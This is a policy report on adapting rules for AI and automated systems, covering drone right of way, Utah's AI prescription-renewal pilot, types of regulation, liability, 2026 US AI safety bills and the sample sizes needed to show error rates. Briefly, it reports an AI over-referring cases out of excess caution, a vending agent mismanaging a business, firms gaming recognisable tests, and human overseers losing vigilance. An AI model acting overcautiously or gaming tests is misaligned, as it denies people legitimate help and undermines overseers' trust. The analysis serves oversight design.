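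The FAA missed the president's February 2026 deadline. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent a final rule for White House review on 10 July without making the contents public. Ryan found it still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The final wording on who yields may therefore differ from the proposal.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

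Medical laws are written on the assumption that a licensed clinician prescribes. State and federal laws technically don't let an AI program handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

Utah's legislature kept the wording of its law but in 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend particular rules for a test. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, and the pilot began in January 2026. For medicines on a list of about 190, the AI may grant 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

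A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

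| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review of renewals | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All, before the pharmacy receives them | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement between AI and doctors, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time taken |

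*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. Under the agreement's limit, if each patient renewed one medicine and requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would see little more than one case per medicine before the AI began issuing renewals without their prior approval.

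The agreement calls its measures "benchmarks" but sets no passing scores for them, and no particular rate of disagreement or number of injuries ends the pilot. State officials have said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two and that they can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. Either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and ordinary licensing enforcement resumes. Otherwise the agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

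This discretion lets officials stop the pilot quickly without proving a breach. It also lets them move to the next phase on evidence that a sceptic would reject, and nobody could show that they had ignored a numerical threshold.

#### What the first results measured

In May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97 per cent of those recommendations, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overcautious.

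"At least one of two" is a lenient test, because a renewal fails only if both doctors object. If the two judged independently, each could have objected to about 17 per cent of the renewals, with both objecting to only 3 per cent (0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03). If they always agreed, each objected to 3 per cent. The headline figure is consistent with either rate, though the two would imply very different levels of safety. The sample was also small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out, though the state has begun an independent review.

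The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, objected that agreement rates alone don't show safety. This seems right, because agreement shows only that the AI decides as doctors do when they look at the same information. If that information omits a failing kidney, the AI and the doctor can agree and both be wrong. Doctronic must report any adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who falls ill two months later may never tell the company.

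An earlier status update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

#### What the professional bodies objected to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that they complained the state had authorised it without consulting them. They argued that even a renewal needs individual judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Public Citizen, a consumer group, backed them.

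The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That answered the objection to phase one but did not defend the later phases, which were the purpose of the pilot. The College had objected to renewals without a doctor's prior approval.

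Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a better argument by comparing the AI with ordinary practice instead of ideal practice. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with limited review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and running out of medicine can harm people too. But the office conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since pharmacists usually talk to patients face to face, and a missing medical record matters most in long-term illness.

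The same memorandum shows that the doctors had found real problems. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It called for patients on certain blood thinners to be asked about bleeding before each renewal and to see a doctor at about three months. It also called for current laboratory results for those drugs and one diuretic, even though it described the list as already excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A high agreement rate across all medicines wouldn't have revealed these risks.

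The prescriber rule also gives patients someone to hold responsible. Under the agreement, a doctor can be the "named prescriber" on a renewal without dealing with the patient, and the state promises not to discipline the doctor for that alone. Injured patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Without those changes, a patient could have had trouble holding either the company or the doctor named on the prescription responsible.

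By October 2026, Utah had widened the experiment to include pilots with three other companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### How the methods of rewriting compare

Regulators in these sectors used six methods, sometimes in combination, and the methods differ in how much of the original protection they keep.

| Method | Example | Effect on the original protection |
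|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret a word | "Driver" means the self-driving system | Kept, because the car's other requirements still applied |
| Grant an exemption | Vehicle petitions, drone waivers | Depends on the conditions attached |
| Keep the result and drop the equipment | Crash protection, stopping distance | Kept for whatever the regulator already measured |
| Drop the equipment and rely on a general duty | Wipers | Weaker, with no specific requirement for rain |
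| Move the duty to another person | Proposed drone right of way | Partly lost for pilots who don't broadcast their position |
| Trade human review for evidence in stages | Utah's pilot | Largely kept in phase one, then only as good as the evidence |

Reinterpretation takes the least work of any method and is the easiest to misuse. It worked for cars because many standards mentioned the driver only as the person who would receive a warning or use a control. But in the welfare office's approval rule, the officer is the safeguard. If a court read "officer" to include the AI agent, the agent could approve its own refusals, and the rule would protect nobody. A drafter can safely reinterpret a word only when the protection comes from something else in the rule.

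Removing the human operator from a rule but keeping the required result works best when a regulator has already measured that result for years, as with braking. Few oversight duties in AI law have such a measure. A legislature that removed the welfare officer from its rules today would first have to create an equivalent of stopping distance.

Staged release can help to create this evidence, because a person stays in place while it accumulates. For a time, every case has both the machine's decision and a human one, which is more than a reinterpretation or a simple exemption produces. But the evidence depends on how carefully the reviewers work. If Utah's doctors had approved renewals as quickly as Cigna's doctors refused claims, agreement would have been close to 100 per cent and the AI would have looked ready for the next phase. To guard against this, the state could plant some plainly unsafe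 renewals in the phase-one queue, such as a blood thinner for a patient who reports bleeding, and exclude agreement figures from reviewers who approve them.

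## Choosing the kind of rule for an AI use

Regulators of cars, drones and prescriptions started from existing rules and had to decide what to do about the person in them. A legislature writing for a new AI use has to choose the kind of rule first. Six questions settle most of that choice. They work best in this order, because a "no" early on can make the later ones pointless:

1. Can the drafter state the harm precisely enough for two inspectors to agree on whether it has happened?
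2. Can anyone measure it soon enough to act?
3. Can the regulator trace it to one firm?
4. Can the firm reverse it?
5. Do firms differ so much that no single method would suit them all?
6. Can the regulator check compliance with the staff and access it has?

### Working through the questions

A wrongful refusal of benefit does well on the first three, since monthly re-examination would reveal it and the refusal letter names the office that sent it. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it does badly even on the first, because inspectors would disagree about when fondness becomes dependence. A performance standard would need a proxy such as hours of use, which would also count people who simply enjoy the conversation.

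Some harms are clear but appear late. If an AI tutor teaches algebra badly, the school may not find out until an exam two years later, after thousands more pupils have used the same tutor. For harms like this, the regulator needs either an earlier measurement that predicts the exam result reasonably well or a rule about how the tutor works.

Tracing harm to the firm responsible is difficult when several firms' systems interact. Ten banks' trading agents might crash a market by selling in response to each other's sales, even if each agent stays within its own loss limit. Tracing is also difficult when one firm builds the system and another uses it. A legislature could hold the welfare office responsible for its refusals and expect it to recover the cost from the provider if the software was at fault. But according to a model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026),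 a group that campaigns on AI risk, developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to push liability onto other businesses.

Reversibility matters because an error-rate rule permits some wrongful refusals, which are easier to accept if the office can pay the claimant back. If an agent might delete the only copy of a hospital's records, the rule should require a safeguard before the action, such as a backup or a delay, regardless of any standard it sets for average results.

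*Management-Based Regulation* argues for management-based rules but also describes when performance and design standards work. A performance standard is workable if measuring results costs little, and a design standard is workable if firms are alike and their technology is stable. Where both are workable, the performance standard will generally cost less. Even where firms are alike, AI technology is often not stable, since a provider may replace the underlying model several times before a regulator can revise the method that a design standard requires.

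The regulator's capacity can override all the earlier answers. An agency with three inspectors can't re-examine refusals from 200 offices, however measurable those refusals are.

| Answers | What they favour |
|---|---|
| The harm is clear, quick to measure, traceable and mostly reversible, and the regulator can check it | Performance standard |
| The harm is slow or costly to measure, but firms are alike and one method works for all of them | Design standard |
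| The harm is slow or costly to measure, firms differ, and the regulator can judge their plans | Management-based rule |
| Nobody can list the harms beforehand, but victims can trace them and the firm can pay | General duty, backed by liability |
| One failure would be grave and irreversible | A required safeguard before the action, in addition to any other rule |
| The regulator can't check anything that matters | No general permission yet, and at most a small supervised trial |

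One system can need more than one kind of rule. A performance standard suits the welfare agent's refusals, but the rule for stopping payments may need to require a delay.

### A cost test

Where both a design standard and a performance standard would work, a drafter can compare their costs. The performance standard is the better choice if

S > M + H

where S is the compliance cost it saves, M is the added cost of monitoring results, and H is the added expected harm from measuring the wrong thing or measuring it badly. *Management-Based Regulation* compares the costs of reaching a given objective, so it has no need for H. A drafter does need it, because firms can meet a badly chosen number and miss the objective, as American refiners did with petrol.

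Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule requires 200 deployers to each employ reviewers at €360,000 a year. Each would spend €150,000 under a rule that sets only the required result.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of required reviewers (200 × €360,000) | €72 million |
| Cost of complying with the result rule (200 × €150,000) | €30 million |
| Saving (S) | €42 million |
| Added monitoring (M) | €20 million |
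| Added harm at which the two rules cost the same | €22 million |

The result rule is better unless it adds more than €22 million of harm, or €110,000 per deployer. If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant €2,000, that is 55 extra wrongful refusals per deployer per year. An office that sends 5,000 refusals a year would reach that number if its error rate rose by 1.1 percentage points. An office that sends 1,000 a day would reach it with a rise of about 0.02 points. Both offices save the same amount on reviewers, but a rise in the error rate would harm far more people at the busier one.

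H is a difference between two rules, so it depends on how good the required reviewers are. If they sign files without reading them, the same errors reach claimants under either rule, and H may be close to zero or negative. If they remove half of the errors, as reviewers at Michigan's unemployment agency may have done, dropping the review requirement could easily do more harm than good. A drafter therefore has to test the existing reviewers before using the formula.

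The number of firms matters too. If the €20 million mostly pays for a central testing unit that costs the same however many offices it serves, the saving with 95 or fewer deployers wouldn't cover it.

The test is unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose the result rule also adds a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs €3 billion. That adds €30 million of expected harm a year, which makes requiring reviewers the better choice. If the chance is half a per cent, the added harm is €15 million, and the result rule could still be better. A few years of records couldn't show which probability is right, so the formula's answer would depend on a guess.

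The total also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. Deployers keep the saving, taxpayers probably pay for the monitoring, and claimants bear the harm, so the rule could face the same political trouble as New Zealand's building code even if the total is favourable.

### The case for regulating performance

*Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that regulators should "regulate performance, not process". In Castro's example of credit scoring, a regulator could require lenders either to train their models on diverse data or to validate that the models assess risk accurately for every legally protected group. Castro prefers the validation rule, partly because it stops lenders from merely ticking boxes.

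A duty to validate a lending model can become box-ticking because it sets no level of accuracy, so a lender could validate a poor model and keep using it. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because lenders learn about repayment only from people who receive loans. If a model wrongly refuses most applicants from one group, the lender never finds out that they would have repaid. A regulator could fix this by having lenders approve a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, although the lenders would bear the losses.

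More recent support comes from banks and insurers. Those that met the Bank of England in early 2026 generally favoured its outcomes-based policies and saw no need for more detailed rules, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026). The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants thought their usual model validation, which depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, couldn't last as AI agents spread. Participants also thought that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. These firms would have to pay for stricter rules, but they may still be right about agents.

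The supervisors' statements are more cautious. In a response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England described existing regulation as "flexible, outcomes-focussed and effective", but did not offer to accept a measured result in place of a person. Members of its AI Consortium, a forum with outside experts, noted that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. In June, a consortium workshop that had defined explainability by outcomes still listed a human in the loop among the features that help achieve it, according to that month's minutes.

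IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published supervisory tools in May that cover AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes them as non-binding and non-prescriptive. The term "outcomes-focussed" seems to have the same ambiguity here as "performance-based" has elsewhere. It refers to broad principles that supervisors interpret, which are closer to a general duty than to a maximum error rate.

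### The case for regulating management

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that neither fixed methods nor uniform tests can be the main way to regulate AI. A ban on using race as an input might not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn the same pattern from postcodes, and the ban could also stop developers from checking for bias. Uniform tests are difficult to apply across AI's many uses. People use the same general-purpose model for software, research and advice, so its possible harms are too numerous to list and often impossible for an outsider to monitor.

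They recommend management-based rules instead, which would also require a firm to keep monitoring its system after release and to open its records to regulators or auditors. They call this a leash because it lets the technology move while someone keeps hold of it.

Food regulation shows why a government might require companies to design their own safety controls. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes, and faster production lines were putting more demands on their time. *Management-Based Regulation* describes the rule that the Department of Agriculture added in 1996. Each plant had to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set its own limit at each point and plan what to do if a reading exceeded the limit. Government inspectors could examine the plant's records and take their own samples.

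Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic pollution in states that required firms to plan for prevention, and fewer illnesses after a food safety planning rule. These findings are encouraging, but they come from industries where people could eventually count the pollution or the illnesses.

They disagree with Castro less than it first appears. They accept performance tests for narrow tasks and say that an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. Castro wants rules for particular uses in particular sectors, not for AI in general. Refusing a benefit is a narrow decision even if the agent making it runs on a general-purpose model. A legislature could therefore set a maximum error rate for the welfare office and impose a management-based rule on the company that built the model.

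### Whether the leash needs a vigilant person

Coglianese and Crum's proposal also assumes human involvement. They say that a leash "mandates vigilant human oversight of AI" and protects people only while someone keeps a firm grip on it. Much of the evidence on AI agents suggests that overseers stop paying attention. If they do, the leash could resemble the approval rule on a larger scale.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not classify her, and the person employed to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night.

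That reviewer would have had days or weeks to think, rather than the 5.6 seconds the person in the car had. Most of the vigilance in their proposal also happens slowly. Managers and engineers decide what to test, investigate failures and revise the plan. With enough time and information, they can do that even if the system acts too fast to follow, so the objection doesn't defeat management-based rules.

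Coglianese and Crum also suggest that firms consider teams in which people and AI work on the same task. If a firm's plan relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes case by case, that person will get as tired as any other reviewer, so the plan should include evidence that the arrangement works.

Planners can also lose interest. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" and produce risk analyses nobody uses, so they want audits. But auditors can also sign plans without reading them, and so can a second auditor who checks the first. Measurements that don't depend on paperwork, such as incident counts or the share of planted errors that the firm's controls catch, are a better safeguard. A management-based rule should require some of these measurements even when they are too rough to support a legal threshold.

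### What liability can and can't do

Lawmakers could make firms pay for the harm they cause, without regulating their methods, results or management. The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026 that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The bill would also allow class actions, and it would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, also relies on product liability to encourage safety.

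The argument for liability is good for harms of ordinary size. Liability doesn't depend on anyone predicting which method works or whether a person will be watching, and the developer usually knows more about the model than a regulator does.

The incentive weakens when a firm could cause more damage than it is worth. *Management-Based Regulation*, citing the economist Steven Shavell, notes that liability alone is sometimes not enough to make firms act in society's interest. Suppose a company worth €10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only €10 million a year.

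A safeguard that costs €50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent €500 million of expected harm but save the company only €5 million. A company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it, even if every court worked perfectly. The company wouldn't learn from experience either, because it would have a 98 per cent chance of going 20 years without the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy, but no insurer could cover a trillion euros or set a premium from past losses.

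Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it can pay, though that limit is higher for richer companies. Liability also works badly for small harms, since few people will sue over a few hundred euros. Class actions partly solve the second problem, but they don't increase what a bankrupt company can pay. For rare and very large harms, the government has to set requirements that apply before the harm occurs.

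### Classifying the proposals of late 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for voluntary commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had made in September. Reuters reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in *The Jerusalem Post*). Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

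These commitments are management-based because the companies promised to have controls, not to achieve a particular result. One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", but a developer could have kept every promise on the list even if its model broke into another firm's network in February.

The auditors will also need standards to audit against. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, had already urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. Deciding what those standards would contain is difficult. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that the blueprint's audits and tests for severe risks rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

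Both points seem right, and together they favour a management-based rule with legal force. Congress could start by requiring companies to carry out the risk analysis and give auditors access, then add numerical limits as tests improve.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, partly does this. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the other provisions in the table, which together use all four kinds of rule.

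| Provision of the SAFE AI Act draft | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Companies adopt safety frameworks and report incidents | Management-based |
| Models meet safety standards set by the government | Performance or design standard, depending on the wording |
| Companies specify and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on development inputs | Management-based if the company picks the limit; if the regulator does, a performance standard for capabilities and a design standard for inputs |
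| Companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" | Design standard |
| Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | General duty |

Government evaluators would work inside the companies, so the regulator could check compliance. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

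Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the rival FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for verification. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a general duty of care for AI firms in September, although the same draft would let the government block unsafe models.

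The SAFE draft's oversight clause needs the most care. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. If Congress wants people involved so that they can correct the research, the regulator will have to show that those people can follow it. If Congress wants them involved to slow the research down, a cap on computing power or on experiments per day would be more reliable, because one person could approve a thousand experiments with a single signature.

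## Defining the outcome and the evidence needed to show it

A drafter who has chosen a performance standard still has to decide what the firm must show. The rule "Wrongful refusals must stay below 2 per cent" does not specify what the 2 per cent is a share of, over what period it is measured, or who has to prove it. Two careful inspectors could therefore visit the same welfare office and disagree about whether it complies.

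### Choices behind a single number

| Choice | Options for the welfare office |
|---|---|
| Which harm | Every wrongful refusal, or refusals weighted by how much the claimant loses |
| Per what unit | Per refusal, per eligible applicant, or per claimant per year |
| For whom | All claimants together, or each group separately |
| Over what period | Each month, or the yearly average |
| Compared with what | A fixed level, the officers who did the job before, or the best available system |
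| Measured when | On test cases before release, or on real decisions in use |

The choice of denominator can change an error rate severalfold. Suppose the office receives 5,000 claims a day, correctly approves 4,000 and refuses 1,000, 20 of them wrongly. It is wrong in 2 per cent of its refusals, but it refuses only 0.5 per cent of the people who are entitled to help. The office could also lower the first figure without helping anyone by attracting more hopeless applications, because each one would add a correct refusal to the total.

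The unit of measurement matters even more when decisions are repeated. Suppose the agent reviews every claimant monthly and wrongly stops 2 per cent of payments each time. If the errors fall at random, a claimant has a 21.5 per cent chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year. If they fall on the same people every month, only 2 per cent of claimants are affected, but each loses twelve payments. The error rate per decision is the same in both cases, so the rule should also require a count of the people affected.

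When an error rate is averaged over a long period, good months can offset terrible ones. An office that gets 1 per cent of refusals wrong for eleven months and 13 per cent wrong in the twelfth averages 2 per cent for the year, if it issues the same number of refusals each month.

How strict the rule is depends on what the agent is compared with. Suppose the officers used to get 5 per cent of refusals wrong, the best system on the market gets 0.5 per cent wrong, and the legislature is considering a fixed limit of 2 per cent. An agent that gets 3 per cent wrong would pass if compared with the officers, but fail if compared with the best system or the fixed limit.

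Requiring an agent only to match the previous human process sets too low a standard if that process was very poor. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong, so an agent that was wrong 40 per cent of the time would have counted as an improvement. Few offices have measured their human error rate. An office that wants to use that rate as a benchmark has to re-examine a sample of its officers' decisions, by the same method it will use for the agent, while those decisions are still representative.

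A fixed level is easier to enforce, but someone has to justify it. Coglianese and Nash distinguish limits based on how much risk is acceptable from limits based on what known technology can achieve. Acceptable risk is the better basis in principle, but it requires knowing how harm rises with the measured quantity, which regulators often don't know. A limit based on the best available system doesn't require that knowledge, but it goes out of date whenever a better system appears. For the welfare office, a sensible compromise is a fixed level at least as strict as the measured human rate, with a date for revising it.

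Tests before release show how a system performs under conditions the tester thought of. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A firm may also cheat on a test it can recognise, as Volkswagen did. But if the regulator measures only real decisions, a bad agent will harm the first claimants before anyone finds out that it is bad. The office should therefore have to pass a test before it switches the agent on, and then stay within a legal limit on real refusals.

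### Medicine caps and air bags

American regulators at first required only that containers for medicines and hazardous household products be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled with the containers too. Many who managed to open an aspirin bottle then left the cap off, which increased the risk of poisoning that the rule was meant to reduce. According to Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, regulators took years to develop a standard that required containers to be both child-resistant and easy for adults to open.

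The original American air bag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed turned out to put children and smaller adults at additional risk, and the government later developed a more sophisticated test for "smart" air bags. Coglianese's essay doesn't give the number of people injured by either mistake, so the two cases show how a standard can backfire but not how often.

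The cap rule measured one goal but ignored another that affected it, a mistake a drafter can guard against by pairing goals. The air bag rule measured the right goal but for only one kind of person, which a drafter can guard against by requiring results for each group.

The welfare office needs paired goals because it could eliminate wrongful refusals by approving everyone. A limit on wrongful approvals would prevent that, and a limit on waiting times would stop the office from leaving difficult claims undecided. A more generous agent makes fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful approvals, so if the legislature limits only one of these errors, the provider chooses the balance between them.

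Checking error rates by group can reverse the conclusion drawn from the overall rate. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 refusals go to disabled claimants, and 11 of those are wrong, compared with 9 of the other 900. The overall error rate is 2 per cent, but the rate is 11 per cent for disabled claimants and 1 per cent for everyone else. A random sample of 200 refusals would contain only about 20 from disabled claimants, too few to measure their error rate with any precision. The rule should therefore require a separate sample for each group it is meant to protect.

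### One model with three scores

Even after a drafter has settled which harm and which people a rule covers, the choice of statistic can decide who passes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

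| How the researchers scored the five best models | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of questions right on a single try | 96 to 98 per cent |
| Share of families with at least one success | 100 per cent |
| Share of families in which the model was consistently right | 80.5 to 92.4 per cent, averaging 85.8 |

If a law required "95 per cent accuracy", all five models would pass on either of the first two measures and fail on the third. A vendor could truthfully advertise its result on any of the three measures.

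Much of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, its chance of making no mistake falls to 54 per cent. This matters for agents, although some mistakes are harmless and an agent can notice and correct others. The exam used single questions, not agents' tasks.

The right statistic depends on how people will use the system. One success in several tries is enough if something can reliably pick out the correct answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics. The welfare office has no such checker and a claimant gets one decision, so the single-try error rate is the natural measure for separate decisions. When an agent gathers records, stops a payment and writes the letter, the office should count the whole case as wrong if any step causes a wrong result. The office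 should also run some claims several times with irrelevant details changed, because two people in the same position shouldn't get different answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept only those original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the scores don't estimate everyday error rates. Of the remaining errors, 73 per cent involved visual perception, which matters more to an office whose claimants send photographs of payslips than to one that receives typed data.

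### How many cases are enough

A low error count is convincing only if the sample is large enough. Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, the tester needs enough cases for a system that bad to have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

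e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

If the tester sees one failure, the relevant probability is that of seeing at most one failure, which is e^(−np) × (1 + np). Setting this to 0.05 gives np ≈ 4.7.

| Limit to be shown | Cases needed with no failures (3/p) | Cases needed with one failure (4.7/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (2 per cent) | 150 | about 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
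| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A single failure in 3,000 cases therefore weakens the claim from "below 1 in 1,000" to "below about 1 in 630". The rule shouldn't let the firm respond by extending the test to 4,700 cases without an adjustment. If a firm can pass with no failures in 3,000 cases or, otherwise, with one failure in 4,700, a system exactly at the limit has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. More extensions would raise that chance further, so the rule should fix the sample size beforehand.

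Requiring a clean record also makes it hard for good systems to pass. An agent that gets 1 per cent of refusals wrong has half the error rate that a 2 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 150 cases without an error. With a sample of 1,000, the office could allow up to 12 errors and still show that the rate is below 2 per cent. The same agent would then pass about 79 per cent of the time. A larger sample costs more but makes the result depend less on luck.

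When the evidence shows neither clear compliance nor clear breach, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit for wrongful refusals is 2 per cent, and an inspector finds five in a sample of 200, or 2.5 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent, so the sample can't prove that the office met the limit or that it exceeded it. Whichever side has the burden of proof, the office or the regulator, will fail. If the legislature doesn't assign that burden, the courts will decide much of how strict the standard is.

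The formula assumes that the checker recognises every failure, which is often untrue in practice. If the officer who re-examines refusals spots only half of the wrongful ones, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 cases with no error found, not 3,000. Planting known errors among the cases can show roughly how many the officer misses.

The test cases must also be independent. A provider could take 30 test claims, change the names and addresses to make 3,000, and report a clean record on all of them. That evidence would be little stronger than evidence from the original 30, because an agent that handles a claim correctly under one name will usually do so under another. The test has to draw its cases from the whole range of claims the office receives, including the awkward ones.

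### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American road deaths were about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

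Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't settle the question before the cars went on sale. That was fair for the test fleets of 2016, but commercial services have since made such distances much easier to reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025.

In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano estimated that the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. The data could therefore support a conclusion about serious crashes as a whole, but hardly any conclusion about deaths alone.

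A regulator has good reason to regulate a more common harm when the worst one is too rare to count. Serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes, so a large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. The comparison between Waymo and human drivers still depends on choices about the human benchmark, such as which roads to include and how to allow for crashes that drivers never report. Waymo also had an interest in the result, so a regulator using such figures would want access to the underlying crash records.

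The definition of failure needs equal care. If a speeding motorist hits a stopped driverless taxi and dies, a count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars includes that death, even though the taxi did nothing wrong. Counting only crashes that were the taxi's fault would require somebody to assign blame, and the company would dispute every case. Counting all crashes is cruder but harder to manipulate, provided that the human benchmark uses the same method.

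### When the system changes or the disaster is rare

The 3/p rule assumes that the system stays the same from the first case to the last. But driverless car companies update their software, and a provider may replace the model inside a welfare agent several times a year. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with each new version. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, an office that sends 1,000 refusals a day would need 30 working days of refusals without an error, and would have to re-examine all 30,000. At 20 minutes a file, that is 10,000 hours of work. If the provider updates the model monthly, the count would always restart before the office reached 30 working days.

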